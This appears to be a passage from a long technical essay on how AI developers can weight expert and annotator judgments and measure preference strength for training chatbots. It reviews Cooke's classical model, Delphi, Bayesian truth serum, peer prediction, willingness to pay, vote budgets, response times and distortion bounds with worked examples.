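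Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one item at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put a coin's probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts should get equal weights, which gives a combined forecast of 0.5. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The combined probability of tails drops to 0.32, and this forecast is then tested on the missing tail. Although nothing is wrong with the weights, removing each of ten tosses in turn cuts the forecast's likelihood to about a hundredth of what it was.

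Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the items, scored the forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In a larger set of studies, Cooke and colleagues found the same in 42 of 49, and the product of the two scores was typically 1.63 times as high as with equal weights. The whole gain came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, though a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5.

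The bias in Clemen's method is real, and 42 out of 49 is hard to attribute to luck. But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both reviews, and the model's success doesn't make any particular set of weights reliable. In an ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test items, analysts calculated the weights from different sets of 13 items. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who think ten items are too few to judge anyone's calibration and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

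Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were noise by shuffling the experts' answers within each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas luck would produce two or three such studies. They also estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and in those panels a developer would lose nothing by weighting everyone equally.

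A developer who can't do all this should at least ask for ranges. Averaging best guesses, the usual shortcut, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as weighting ranges equally and 1.65 times as large as weighting them by performance. Most of the improvement therefore came from using ranges. The 1.65 figure also somewhat overstates the benefit of performance weighting, because it was measured on the same items used to set the weights.

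The method also works on AI feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that the weights gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration, though not the best result on every measure. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable, and majority vote was competitive when all of them were strong.

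### Credentials, reputation and self-rating

Every expert in Cooke's 49 studies had been vetted in some way, yet about three-quarters of the 530 had calibration scores below 0.05. In an earlier count of 33 studies, reported in Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Poorly calibrated experts may still know their subject. A pharmacist can be excellent at spotting wrong doses and still give ranges that are far too narrow, and a developer who relied on her stated confidence would be misled.

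Credentials separate experts from beginners. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions. Among qualified people, status seems much less useful to a developer. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman and colleagues, 2011), experts predicted how well they and their peers would do on test questions. The experts agreed fairly well about who was best, but their rankings poorly predicted who did best.

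Self-rating is better than nothing on some subjects. In Kruger and Dunning's experiments, people who rated themselves higher tended to do better on logic and humour, but not on grammar, even though weak performers overrated themselves and strong ones underrated themselves. The lay people who tried to tell doctors' answers from AI answers were equally confident when right and when wrong. So a developer can use a pharmacy degree to decide whom to test on drug doses, and then set the weights from their test results.

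### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Experts may also judge better after hearing one another's reasons, but they may defer to whoever is most senior or talks most. Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this deference. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and they answer again, usually for two or three rounds.

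Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted earlier experiments in which Delphi did better than a simple average of people's independent answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. The criticism is fair when the organisers continue until everyone agrees, but they can stop earlier and report how much the answers still differ.

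The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with open discussion. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies between the two extremes. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ, which often reveals that people understood the question differently. The experts don't need to reach a consensus. Each privately gives a new estimate, and the facilitator combines these with or without performance weights.

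For annotation, this procedure suits a small set of hard cases. The developer should keep the labels annotators gave before the discussion, because their errors are no longer independent afterwards.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Sometimes the developer has no answer key but suspects that a minority knows something the majority doesn't. The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed asking each person what the answer is and what share of the others will give each answer. The second question helps because people with special knowledge often know that most others lack it.

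Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a patient's dose is correct. It is the standard dose, but wrong for her because her kidneys are weak. Sixty-five annotators miss this and say "correct", and they expect 90% of the others to agree. The 35 who notice say "wrong", but they expect 75% to say "correct", since the point is easy to miss. On average, the annotators predict that about 15% will say "wrong", but 35% do. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, so it picks "wrong", which is the right answer. Log-odds weights could produce that answer only if the developer already knew which annotators were better.

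Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) turns the same comparison into a score for each person. The main part is

ln(actual share giving your answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Here it is 13.8% for "wrong", so those who said "wrong" score ln(0.35/0.138), or 0.93, and those who said "correct" score −0.26. A second part rewards accurate predictions. Prelec proved that in a large group honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, even for questions of opinion. The proof relies on people treating their own view as evidence about how common it is, so that those who hold an opinion expect it to be more widespread than others do.

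Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested the surprisingly popular rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It has done less well at predicting future events. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) applied it to football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections, and it did slightly better than other methods when the forecasters had shown expertise on a test.

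The rule fails when the minority is misinformed and the majority underestimates how large it is. Suppose 80 people correctly say that antibiotics don't cure colds and expect only 5% to disagree, while the other 20 say that antibiotics do cure colds and expect 40% to share their view. The rule chooses the false answer because its actual share, 20%, is higher than the average prediction of 12%. The rule also can't find knowledge that nobody in the group has.

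For questions of taste, a surprisingly popular answer has no useful meaning. If 40% of users like bullet points and people expected 25%, bullet points are surprisingly popular, but 60% of users still don't like them.

### Letting people place their own votes

Bradley and Thompson wanted to use differences in competence without having anyone rank the voters. In *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (2011), they give each person as many votes as there are statements to judge, and a person can put several votes on one statement and none on another. Everyone has the same total influence, and people who want the group to find the truth will put their votes on the statements they know most about.

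In Bradley and Thompson's example, people vote on whether each of five statements is true or false. Each person has an 88% chance of being right about one statement, 72% about another, then 51%, 30% and 14%, and different people are best at different statements. When 15 people each cast one vote per statement, the group is right 54% of the time. Under Bradley and Thompson's rule, each person puts three votes on her best statement and two on her second best, and the group is right 97% of the time. The log-odds rule reaches 99%, but it requires measuring every person's competence on every statement, while Bradley and Thompson's rule only requires people to know which subjects they are best at.

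The gain depends on why people place their votes where they do. Suppose the same 15 people each put all five votes on the statement they care about most, with three people to a statement, and what they care about is unrelated to what they know. The group is then right about 52% of the time. If the three people who care most about a statement are those with a 30% chance of being right, the group is right only 21% of the time. A patient might well put all five votes on whether a medicine causes a side effect because she is frightened of it, and a pharmacologist might do the same because she has studied it, but the developer couldn't tell these reasons apart from the votes alone.

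Bradley and Thompson explicitly assume that voters care only about the truth. They suggest that if voters have other motives, the rule could instead let them show how strongly they feel. A developer who doesn't know whether her annotators voted to find the truth or to show how strongly they felt can't use the votes as epistemic weights or as a measure of preference strength.

### Weights from a short knowledge test

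*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) replaces self-assessment with a test. In its Epistemic Shared-Choice Mechanism, participants write multiple-choice questions about the decision, and their peers review the questions for relevance, clarity, bias and accuracy. Each participant then answers about ten questions written by others and casts a vote weighted in proportion to their score.

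A wrong answer to a question with q options loses 1/(q − 1) points, so random guessing scores zero on average. With four options, someone with seven right and three wrong scores 7 − 1 = 6 out of 10, for a weight of 0.6. A minimum score, say 1, gives even a guesser a weight of at least 0.1, and the maximum weight is 1. The best-informed voter therefore has at most ten times the influence of the least informed, and caring more about the issue doesn't increase anyone's weight.

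Manfredi also offers a log-odds version, which a developer shouldn't copy as written. It treats the test score as the probability of being right, but the penalty for guessing has already lowered that score. Someone with six right and four wrong gets a score of 0.47, and any score below 0.5 produces a negative weight. Their vote would count against the option they chose, even though they did more than twice as well as a guesser. The simple proportional version avoids this problem.

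The evidence so far is mathematical. In Manfredi's calculations for 501 voters, the gains over majority rule were largest where average competence was near one half, especially when a well-informed minority voted alongside people who were mostly guessing. The calculations assume that people vote sincerely and independently, and that the test measures the same competence as the vote. The last assumption is the weakest, since someone can know many facts about a medicine and still misjudge whether an answer about it is safe. Peer review also can't remove errors that most peers share, so a test could reduce the influence of people who know better.

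### Incentives to fake expertise

When competence brings annotators more influence or better pay, they have a reason to fake it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many online workers lie about their experience to get better-paid tasks. Test items catch this fairly easily, but weights based on agreement, such as those from Dawid–Skene, can make the problem worse.

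Hao and Duan proved that an annotator can raise her Dawid–Skene weight by reporting what the majority reports instead of what she believes. Suppose five annotators each start with an estimated accuracy of 0.70, and the developer gives that estimate as much weight as ten test answers. Four approve a dose that the fifth thinks is wrong. If she says so, her estimated accuracy falls to 0.64, but if she approves it too, it rises to 0.73. An expert who expects to be outvoted therefore loses influence by answering honestly on the items where the developer most needs her.

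The proof uses an unusual definition of honesty, under which a truthful annotator who is 70% sure of "yes" answers at random, saying "yes" 70% of the time. Most people would call it honest to give their best guess. By that standard, an annotator whose best guess matches the majority's has nothing to gain by lying, but as the example shows, one whose best guess differs still has an incentive to lie.

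Their remedy is to ask for probabilities and check them against outcomes that become known later, such as traffic data from road sensors. After each round, the platform multiplies an annotator's weight by

1 − α × (report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α sets the size of the penalty. (With several items, it averages the squared errors.) Someone who is 70% sure expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.30 if she pretends to be certain, so honesty pays. Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. Suppose the platform instead gave a weight of 1 for being within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for being within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who is 60% sure would then expect a weight of 0.3 for honesty and 0.6 for exaggerating.

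When the developer will never observe an outcome, it can use peer prediction, which scores each annotator against another annotator's answers. The simplest version pays for every match, which can reward laziness. Suppose two careful annotators each approve 90% of doses. They both approve 84% and both reject 4%, so they agree on 88%. If one stopped reading and approved everything, she would agree with the other on 90% and earn more.

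Two better-known versions correct this:

| Payment rule | Average score for careful work | Average score for always approving |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement: 1 point for each match | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Peer truth serum: a match earns more if the answer is rare | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Correlated agreement: subtract matches with the other person's answers to different questions | 0.06 | 0 |

These guarantees concern average scores, so a bonus for passing a threshold can again tempt annotators to gamble. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix for yes-or-no questions. The developer decides in advance how many "yes" answers each annotator should have and randomly flips any surplus, which makes it pointless to favour the common answer. If annotators' honest answers are positively correlated, honesty is then the best strategy under any payment that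 rises with the score.

Peer prediction mainly encourages effort and honesty. It assumes that the other annotators are honest, and it rewards agreement on a mistake as readily as agreement on the truth. The Bayesian truth serum can let an informed minority outscore the majority. It may also discourage false claims of knowledge. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items.

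### Choosing test items

A test measures competence only at the kind of question it contains, so test items should be as close as possible to the real work. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* makes this a requirement of the classical model. A pharmacology exam would be a poor test for annotators who check chatbot answers, because they have to notice a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph. Real chatbot answers that two pharmacists have checked against a reference work would be much better. Planted errors are easier to produce, but they may be more obvious than the model's own.

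The items should also be hard in a way that tests the expertise the real task needs. In the World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the researchers expected experts to give ranges that usually contained the true values, not to know the values themselves. An item that anyone can look up in ten seconds tests searching, which is fine only if the annotators will also search in the real task. Cooke and colleagues advise writing the real question as a precise experiment, since this often brings to mind a similar unpublished measurement. They also recommend having a subject specialist on the team.

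About half the test items should contain errors, even if only one chatbot answer in ten does. Otherwise the test will include too few wrong doses to measure well how often an annotator catches them. The developer should still use the real error rate to set the starting odds that an answer is wrong. Mixing a few test items at a time into ordinary work keeps annotators from noticing the test and being more careful than usual. Replacing the items regularly limits the damage if the answers leak.

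Distinguishing an annotator with competence 0.8 from one with 0.9 takes about 200 test items per annotator, at the usual standards of statistical confidence. Few developers can give that many, but twenty or thirty are enough to identify someone who is guessing, and weights that allow for uncertainty will keep the other annotators' weights from differing too much. Items that depend on the same fact provide less information than the same number of independent items. If five questions depend on one dosing table, an annotator who misreads it gets all five wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction to the calibration score for this dependence.

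Each kind of question needs its own test. To find out whether a pharmacist can judge clarity, the developer could show her several leaflets, ask which instructions patients will misunderstand, and compare her predictions with what patients did. No such test exists for taste, because an answer key made from the developer's favourite answers would only measure how often annotators agree with the developer.

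## Measuring preference strength and stakes

To set a welfare weight, a developer needs to know how much an annotator cares about an outcome and how much she stands to lose. Test items measure only how often she is right. Developers usually begin with preference strength because people can report it, but every common measure of it is also affected by other things, such as how certain people are or how much money they have.

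### What choices leave out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices treats the two improvements as equally large.

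Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model a person would like best. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two people may agree about which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their choices between answers are identical, so any method must give them the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them. Training routinely makes such trade-offs. In an ordinary run that Whitfill and Slocum followed, the model improved overall but got worse on 27% of the prompts they tracked.

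People choose less consistently when they hardly care, so their choices contain some information about preference strength. If the same person compared the same two answers many times, a developer could work out how strongly she preferred one of them. But most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much users can lose when a developer pools such choices from people who want different things.

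Their measure, distortion, is the average benefit that users would get from the best permitted model, divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one. A method's distortion is the highest value this ratio can reach for any population of users. A value of 1 is perfect, and 2.5 means that users may get only 40% of what they could have had. Each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and someone who gets u_A from answer A and u_B from answer B picks A with probability

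1/(1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where β measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more.

Suppose β is 5 and a chatbot has 100 users. Answer A warns about a drug interaction that affects 20 of them, and each of the 20 gains 1 unit from it. The other 80 gain nothing from A, but each gains 0.1 units from answer B because it is shorter. Each of the 20 picks A 99.3% of the time, and each of the 80 picks B 62% of the time. On average the vote is evenly split, although A is worth 20 units in total and B only 8. The 20 care ten times as much, but their choice probabilities are only four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points compared with 12), because a probability can't exceed 100%. If there are many answers like B, they all tie with A and with one another. The developer can then only guess which answer is best, so users will almost certainly get 8 units instead of 20, a distortion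 of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains the model towards a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. Standard training does worse, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

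| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit on the worst case for standard training, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the worst case is about β/2 for Nash learning and between about β and β²/4 for standard training. The guarantees weaken as people choose more reliably, because inconsistency in their choices was the only sign of how much they cared.

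Developers normally limit how far the model can stray. Nash learning's guarantee stays the same under such a limit, but the worst case for standard training grows exponentially with β. That worst case has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

For example, suppose β is 10 and almost every comparison in the data involves an answer C that the starting model hardly ever gives. The limit prevents training from making C common, so in practice the choice is between A and B. Of 10,000 users, 9,998 gain 0.1 from A, nothing from B and 1 from C. The other two gain 1 from B and nothing from A or C. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 and A only 2.2, because those two users pick B every time. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training favours B, although A is worth 500 times as much to the average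 user.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much real users lose. They also assume that every user has the same β and that one user's unit of benefit equals another's, which a developer can't check from the choices.

### When groups can get different answers

A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, as women and parents do. The method can give different groups different answers. With enough comparisons, each group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches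 1.

A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Ordinary Nash learning was therefore worse for that group than serving coffees at random.

The developer has to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, during both training and use. The guarantee also covers only a group's average, so a few members with a lot at stake can still lose out. Because the method compares each group only with its own best result, it can't determine whose interests should prevail when everyone has to get the same answer.

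### Rating scales

The easiest way to measure preference strength is to ask annotators for it. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) had to describe their chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option combines small differences with uncertainty about which answer is better. Someone who is certain that two answers differ only by a comma would choose it, but so would a man on a blood thinner who can't tell which of two answers about a missed tablet is right, even though the wrong one could kill him.

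The scale for Meta's next model ended with "marginally better" instead, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That wording is clearer, but it gives unsure annotators no separate option. Meta then trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings, which probably removed many comparisons from annotators who were unsure, along with those from annotators who had little preference.

Other developers collect the ratings and ignore them. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), about 18% of the choices were only "slightly better", and the researchers treated them like the rest. Llama 2's developers did use the ratings, by subtracting a margin m from the difference between the two scores:

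P = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

When the margin m is 1, a preferred response that scores 1 point higher than the other gets a probability of only 50%, so training pushes the scores further apart. Pairs with stronger preference ratings get larger margins.

The developer has to choose the size of the margins, because the ratings only rank preferences by strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses equal steps by default, so the third level gets three times the margin of the first. But an annotator who ticks "much better" hasn't said that the difference is three times as large as it would be for "slightly better".

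There is evidence that the ratings measure something. Llama 2's helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had rated the answer "significantly better", and 54.7% of the time at the weak end of the scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs again in a second session. They preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference between those two rates is small enough to be chance. More importantly, the patterns in both studies would also appear if the scale measured only certainty, since people who are sure of a choice tend to repeat it.

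A developer can avoid the problem by asking two questions: "How much would it matter to you which answer you got?" and "How sure are you that you picked the better one?" The man on the blood thinner could then say that the choice matters enormously to him but that he has no idea whether he picked the better answer.

### Willingness to pay

Money has a natural unit, since $5 is five times $1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators provided more than 25,000 judgments for the dataset, CardinalPrefs, and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. The amounts mostly look sensible. In one judgment, the amount is 6.34 for getting a list of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. In another, it is 0.13 for getting the better of two adequate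 explanations of "nuclear family".

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on only the choices, and tested both on amounts that neither had trained on. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. The amounts therefore contain more than noise, but a model trained to predict amounts ought to predict them better than one trained only on choices.

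Another of their experiments is more convincing. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for training on choices.

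With a full chatbot model trained on the real data, the two methods did about equally well at producing the preferred answer (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on amounts did better when larger amounts counted for more (56.7% versus 52.8%). It did worse on differences of style (55.6% versus 66.7%), as one would expect from a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones.

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators stated payments but didn't make them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments didn't differ greatly, but that research can't resolve a second problem: the annotators weren't the people who needed the answers. Someone who earns about $15 an hour to value a reply to a stranger's question is mostly estimating how much the reply would matter to the stranger, which is a factual judgment that can be wrong. Whitfill and Slocum also paid bonuses for agreeing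 with other annotators, which gave people a reason to guess the amount others would usually give.

For welfare weights, the most serious problem is that Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by the spread of that annotator's answers. Suppose Priya would pay $1, $2 and $9 for three improvements, and Quinn would pay $10, $20 and $90. After the division, their numbers are identical. This is a useful correction if Quinn is just richer, but if Quinn is seriously ill and Priya is only curious, it removes the difference that a welfare weight is meant to reflect. The division did less harm in the original study because Whitfill and Slocum were trying to learn only the developer's preference, not to balance different people's interests.

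Using the amounts unadjusted gives richer people more influence. Someone with ten times as much spare money may offer ten times as much for the same benefit, because each dollar matters less to them. Whitfill and Slocum assume in their mathematics that a dollar is always worth the same. The amounts alone can't show how much of the gap between Priya and Quinn comes from wealth and how much from need.

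### Budgets of votes

A developer can also give everyone the same number of votes and see which questions they use them on. With storable votes, a person can save votes from one question to use on another. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, credit the idea to Casella and, independently, Hortala-Vallve. In quadratic voting, each additional vote on a question uses more credits than the last, so that n votes use n² credits. Posner and Weyl, in *Voting Squared*, defend it by arguing that giving each person one vote fails to give proportional weight to people with stronger interests.

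Suppose Mia, Noor and Omar vote on whether a chatbot should add a warning about alcohol and whether it should use bullet points. Mia wants the warning but not the bullet points, and she cares three times as much about the warning as about the bullet points. Noor and Omar want the opposite on both, and they care three times as much about the bullet points as about the warning.

| Rule | Warning, for and against | Bullet points, for and against |
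|---|---|---|
| One vote per question | 1 to 2, fails | 2 to 1, passes |
| Two storable votes each | 2 to 0, passes | 4 to 0, passes |
| Ten quadratic credits each | 3 to 2, passes | 6 to 1, passes |

With quadratic credits, Mia casts three votes for the warning (9 credits) and one against bullet points (1 credit). Her first vote on a question takes 1 credit, her second takes 3 and her third takes 5, so she does best by spreading her votes in proportion to how much she cares about each question. With storable votes, a second vote on the same question uses no more of her budget than the first. She would put both votes on the warning even if it mattered only slightly more to her than the bullet points, so her votes show which question matters more to her but not by how much.

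Neither system compares the strength of Mia's preferences with the others'. Even if the warning could save her life while Noor and Omar have only mild tastes, all three still have ten credits each. The result also depends on what else is on the ballot. If the developer adds two more questions that matter to Mia as much as the warning does, and not at all to Noor or Omar, she can cast only about 1.8 votes for the warning and it fails. Charging real money would allow comparisons between people, but then rich people could buy more votes.

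### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. For example, users who badly want to skip a product usually do so at once, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out. Response times are attractive because developers can record them without asking annotators for anything extra.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. As a person thinks, evidence for one option builds up at an average rate r, her preference strength, with random ups and downs along the way. She chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple consequence of this model. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and the threshold is 1, then

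r = average choice / average decision time

| Preference strength r | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

A developer would need thousands of choices to tell a strength of 3 from a strength of 5, but decision time falls by 40% between the two. Decision times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong, because that is when choices help least. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a similar case for learning a new annotator's preferences from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not always enough to do this, but that choices combined with decision times are.

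The model works less well for comparing people, because cautious people set a higher threshold. If Mia's threshold is 2 and the developer assumes it is 1, the formula gives half her true preference strength. The formula overstates preference strength for careless annotators, since someone who clicks without reading seems to have very strong preferences.

Reading time also makes it harder to infer preference strength from response times. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on images, and researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant. With text, this time varies and can be much longer than the decision time. If two decisions take 2 and 4 seconds after 30 seconds of reading, the recorded times are 32 and 34 seconds, and a twofold difference in strength looks like a 6% difference.

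In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, the dataset in which annotators had often disagreed about chatbot answers. They compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length, but the times weren't a useful signal. They suspect that the extra forms annotators had to fill in obscured the relationship between time and preference strength. Using annotators' own ratings of strength instead improved the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be luck. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair improved it by 3.0 points.

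That last result is useful for training a reward model, but agreement doesn't measure preference strength. Four people will agree about a spelling mistake that none of them minds, and may disagree about a side effect that matters a great deal to each of them.

### Comparing one person with another

All these measures work better for comparisons within one person than between people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored items from 1 to 5. Each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two people who feel the same may use such a scale quite differently.

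If the developer uses the raw scores, people who tend to give extreme scores get more influence. If she rescales everyone's scores to the same spread, she assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total. She makes much the same assumption if she gives everyone a fixed budget of votes. No choice is neutral, so she should record the assumption she made and check whether a different one would change the result.

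A common reference can help compare preference strength between people. Whitfill and Slocum let some annotators value every improvement relative to one reference improvement, which counted as 1. The comparison works only if the reference matters about equally to everyone. An hour's wait at a pharmacy would be a better reference than a clearer paragraph, though the wait would still matter more to someone with a sick child at home.

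### Exaggeration

People have a reason to overstate their preferences when stronger preferences carry more weight. Suppose a developer averages ratings on a 100-point scale, and four annotators have given 40, 45, 55 and 60. A fifth thinks the right figure is 60. If she says so, the average is 52, but if she says 100, the average is 60. Using the median would remove this incentive, because the median is 55 whether she says 60 or 100. But the median ignores how far apart the answers are, so it also ignores honest reports of strong feeling.

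A vote budget discourages exaggeration, since votes used on one question aren't available for another, but people can still vote strategically. Suppose Omar expects the bullet points to win comfortably. He can put three votes against the warning and only one on bullet points. The warning then fails by 4 to 3 and the bullet points still pass by 4 to 1, so he gets both results he wants. The developer would conclude from his votes that he cares most about the warning, when he put three votes there because he expected them to change the result.

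Compensating people who lost an earlier vote creates a similar incentive. Biard and colleagues study a rule under which people on the winning side of one vote count for less in the next. In their example, four of five voters benefit from the first project, and each winner later counts as 0.6 of a vote. One of the four gains very little from the project. If she votes against it, it still passes 3 to 2, and she keeps her full vote for the second project. A developer who assumed her first vote was sincere would wrongly conclude that she opposed the project.

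Hired annotators have less to gain from steering the result than users or campaigners do. The risk of steering grows when a developer invites affected parties to take part and tells them that stronger feelings will count for more.

### Unstable answers

Sometimes there is hardly any preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in one dataset where an annotator rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, then 50, then 100. A developer who had only the last score would think the annotator had a very strong preference.

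The researchers classified 57% of the inconsistent cases as "non-attitudes", where the exchange gave the annotator no real basis for a preference. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems most important at the time. For instance, one annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because they cover only inconsistent cases and the researchers judged the causes from the content.

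The wording of a request also affects its rating. One annotator gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though the requests meant the same thing. Across the pairs of prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Besides repeating questions, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording them, changing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value. Developers can't easily screen people for inconsistency in advance, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. If answers about greetings vary wildly, the developer can drop them. But if someone picks A three times out of four, she may have a weak but real preference for A, and the average of her answers is more informative than any single one.

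A person can still have something at stake when their answers are unstable. For example, a patient who can't decide how much a side effect would bother her will still have to live with it.

### Working out stakes from circumstances

Developers can often learn more about stakes by asking what will happen to people than by asking how they feel. The work has four steps:

1. List everyone the choice affects, including people who never use the system. If a chatbot wrongly says that it is safe to drive after taking a sedative, other people on the road are at risk too.
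2. Describe what would happen to each group under each answer, and estimate how likely it is.
3. Judge how bad each outcome would be, how long it would last and whether the person could undo it.
4. Check the description with affected parties, who may know about consequences that the developer has missed.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a painkiller. Answer A warns against taking it with blood thinners, and answer B leaves out the warning. Thirty of the users take blood thinners and don't know about the danger. Without the warning, each of them has a 1% chance of a serious bleed, so the developer should expect 0.3 bleeds. For the other 970, the warning is just an extra sentence to read. All 1,000 users mildly prefer B because it is shorter, and every measure of preference strength would favour it.

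The warning is worthwhile if a serious bleed is more than about 3,200 times as bad as reading an unnecessary sentence (970 divided by 0.3), and few people would dispute that it is. The developer can therefore see that A is better without a precise value for the harm of a bleed. Rough estimates of harm are often good enough when the stakes are this uneven.

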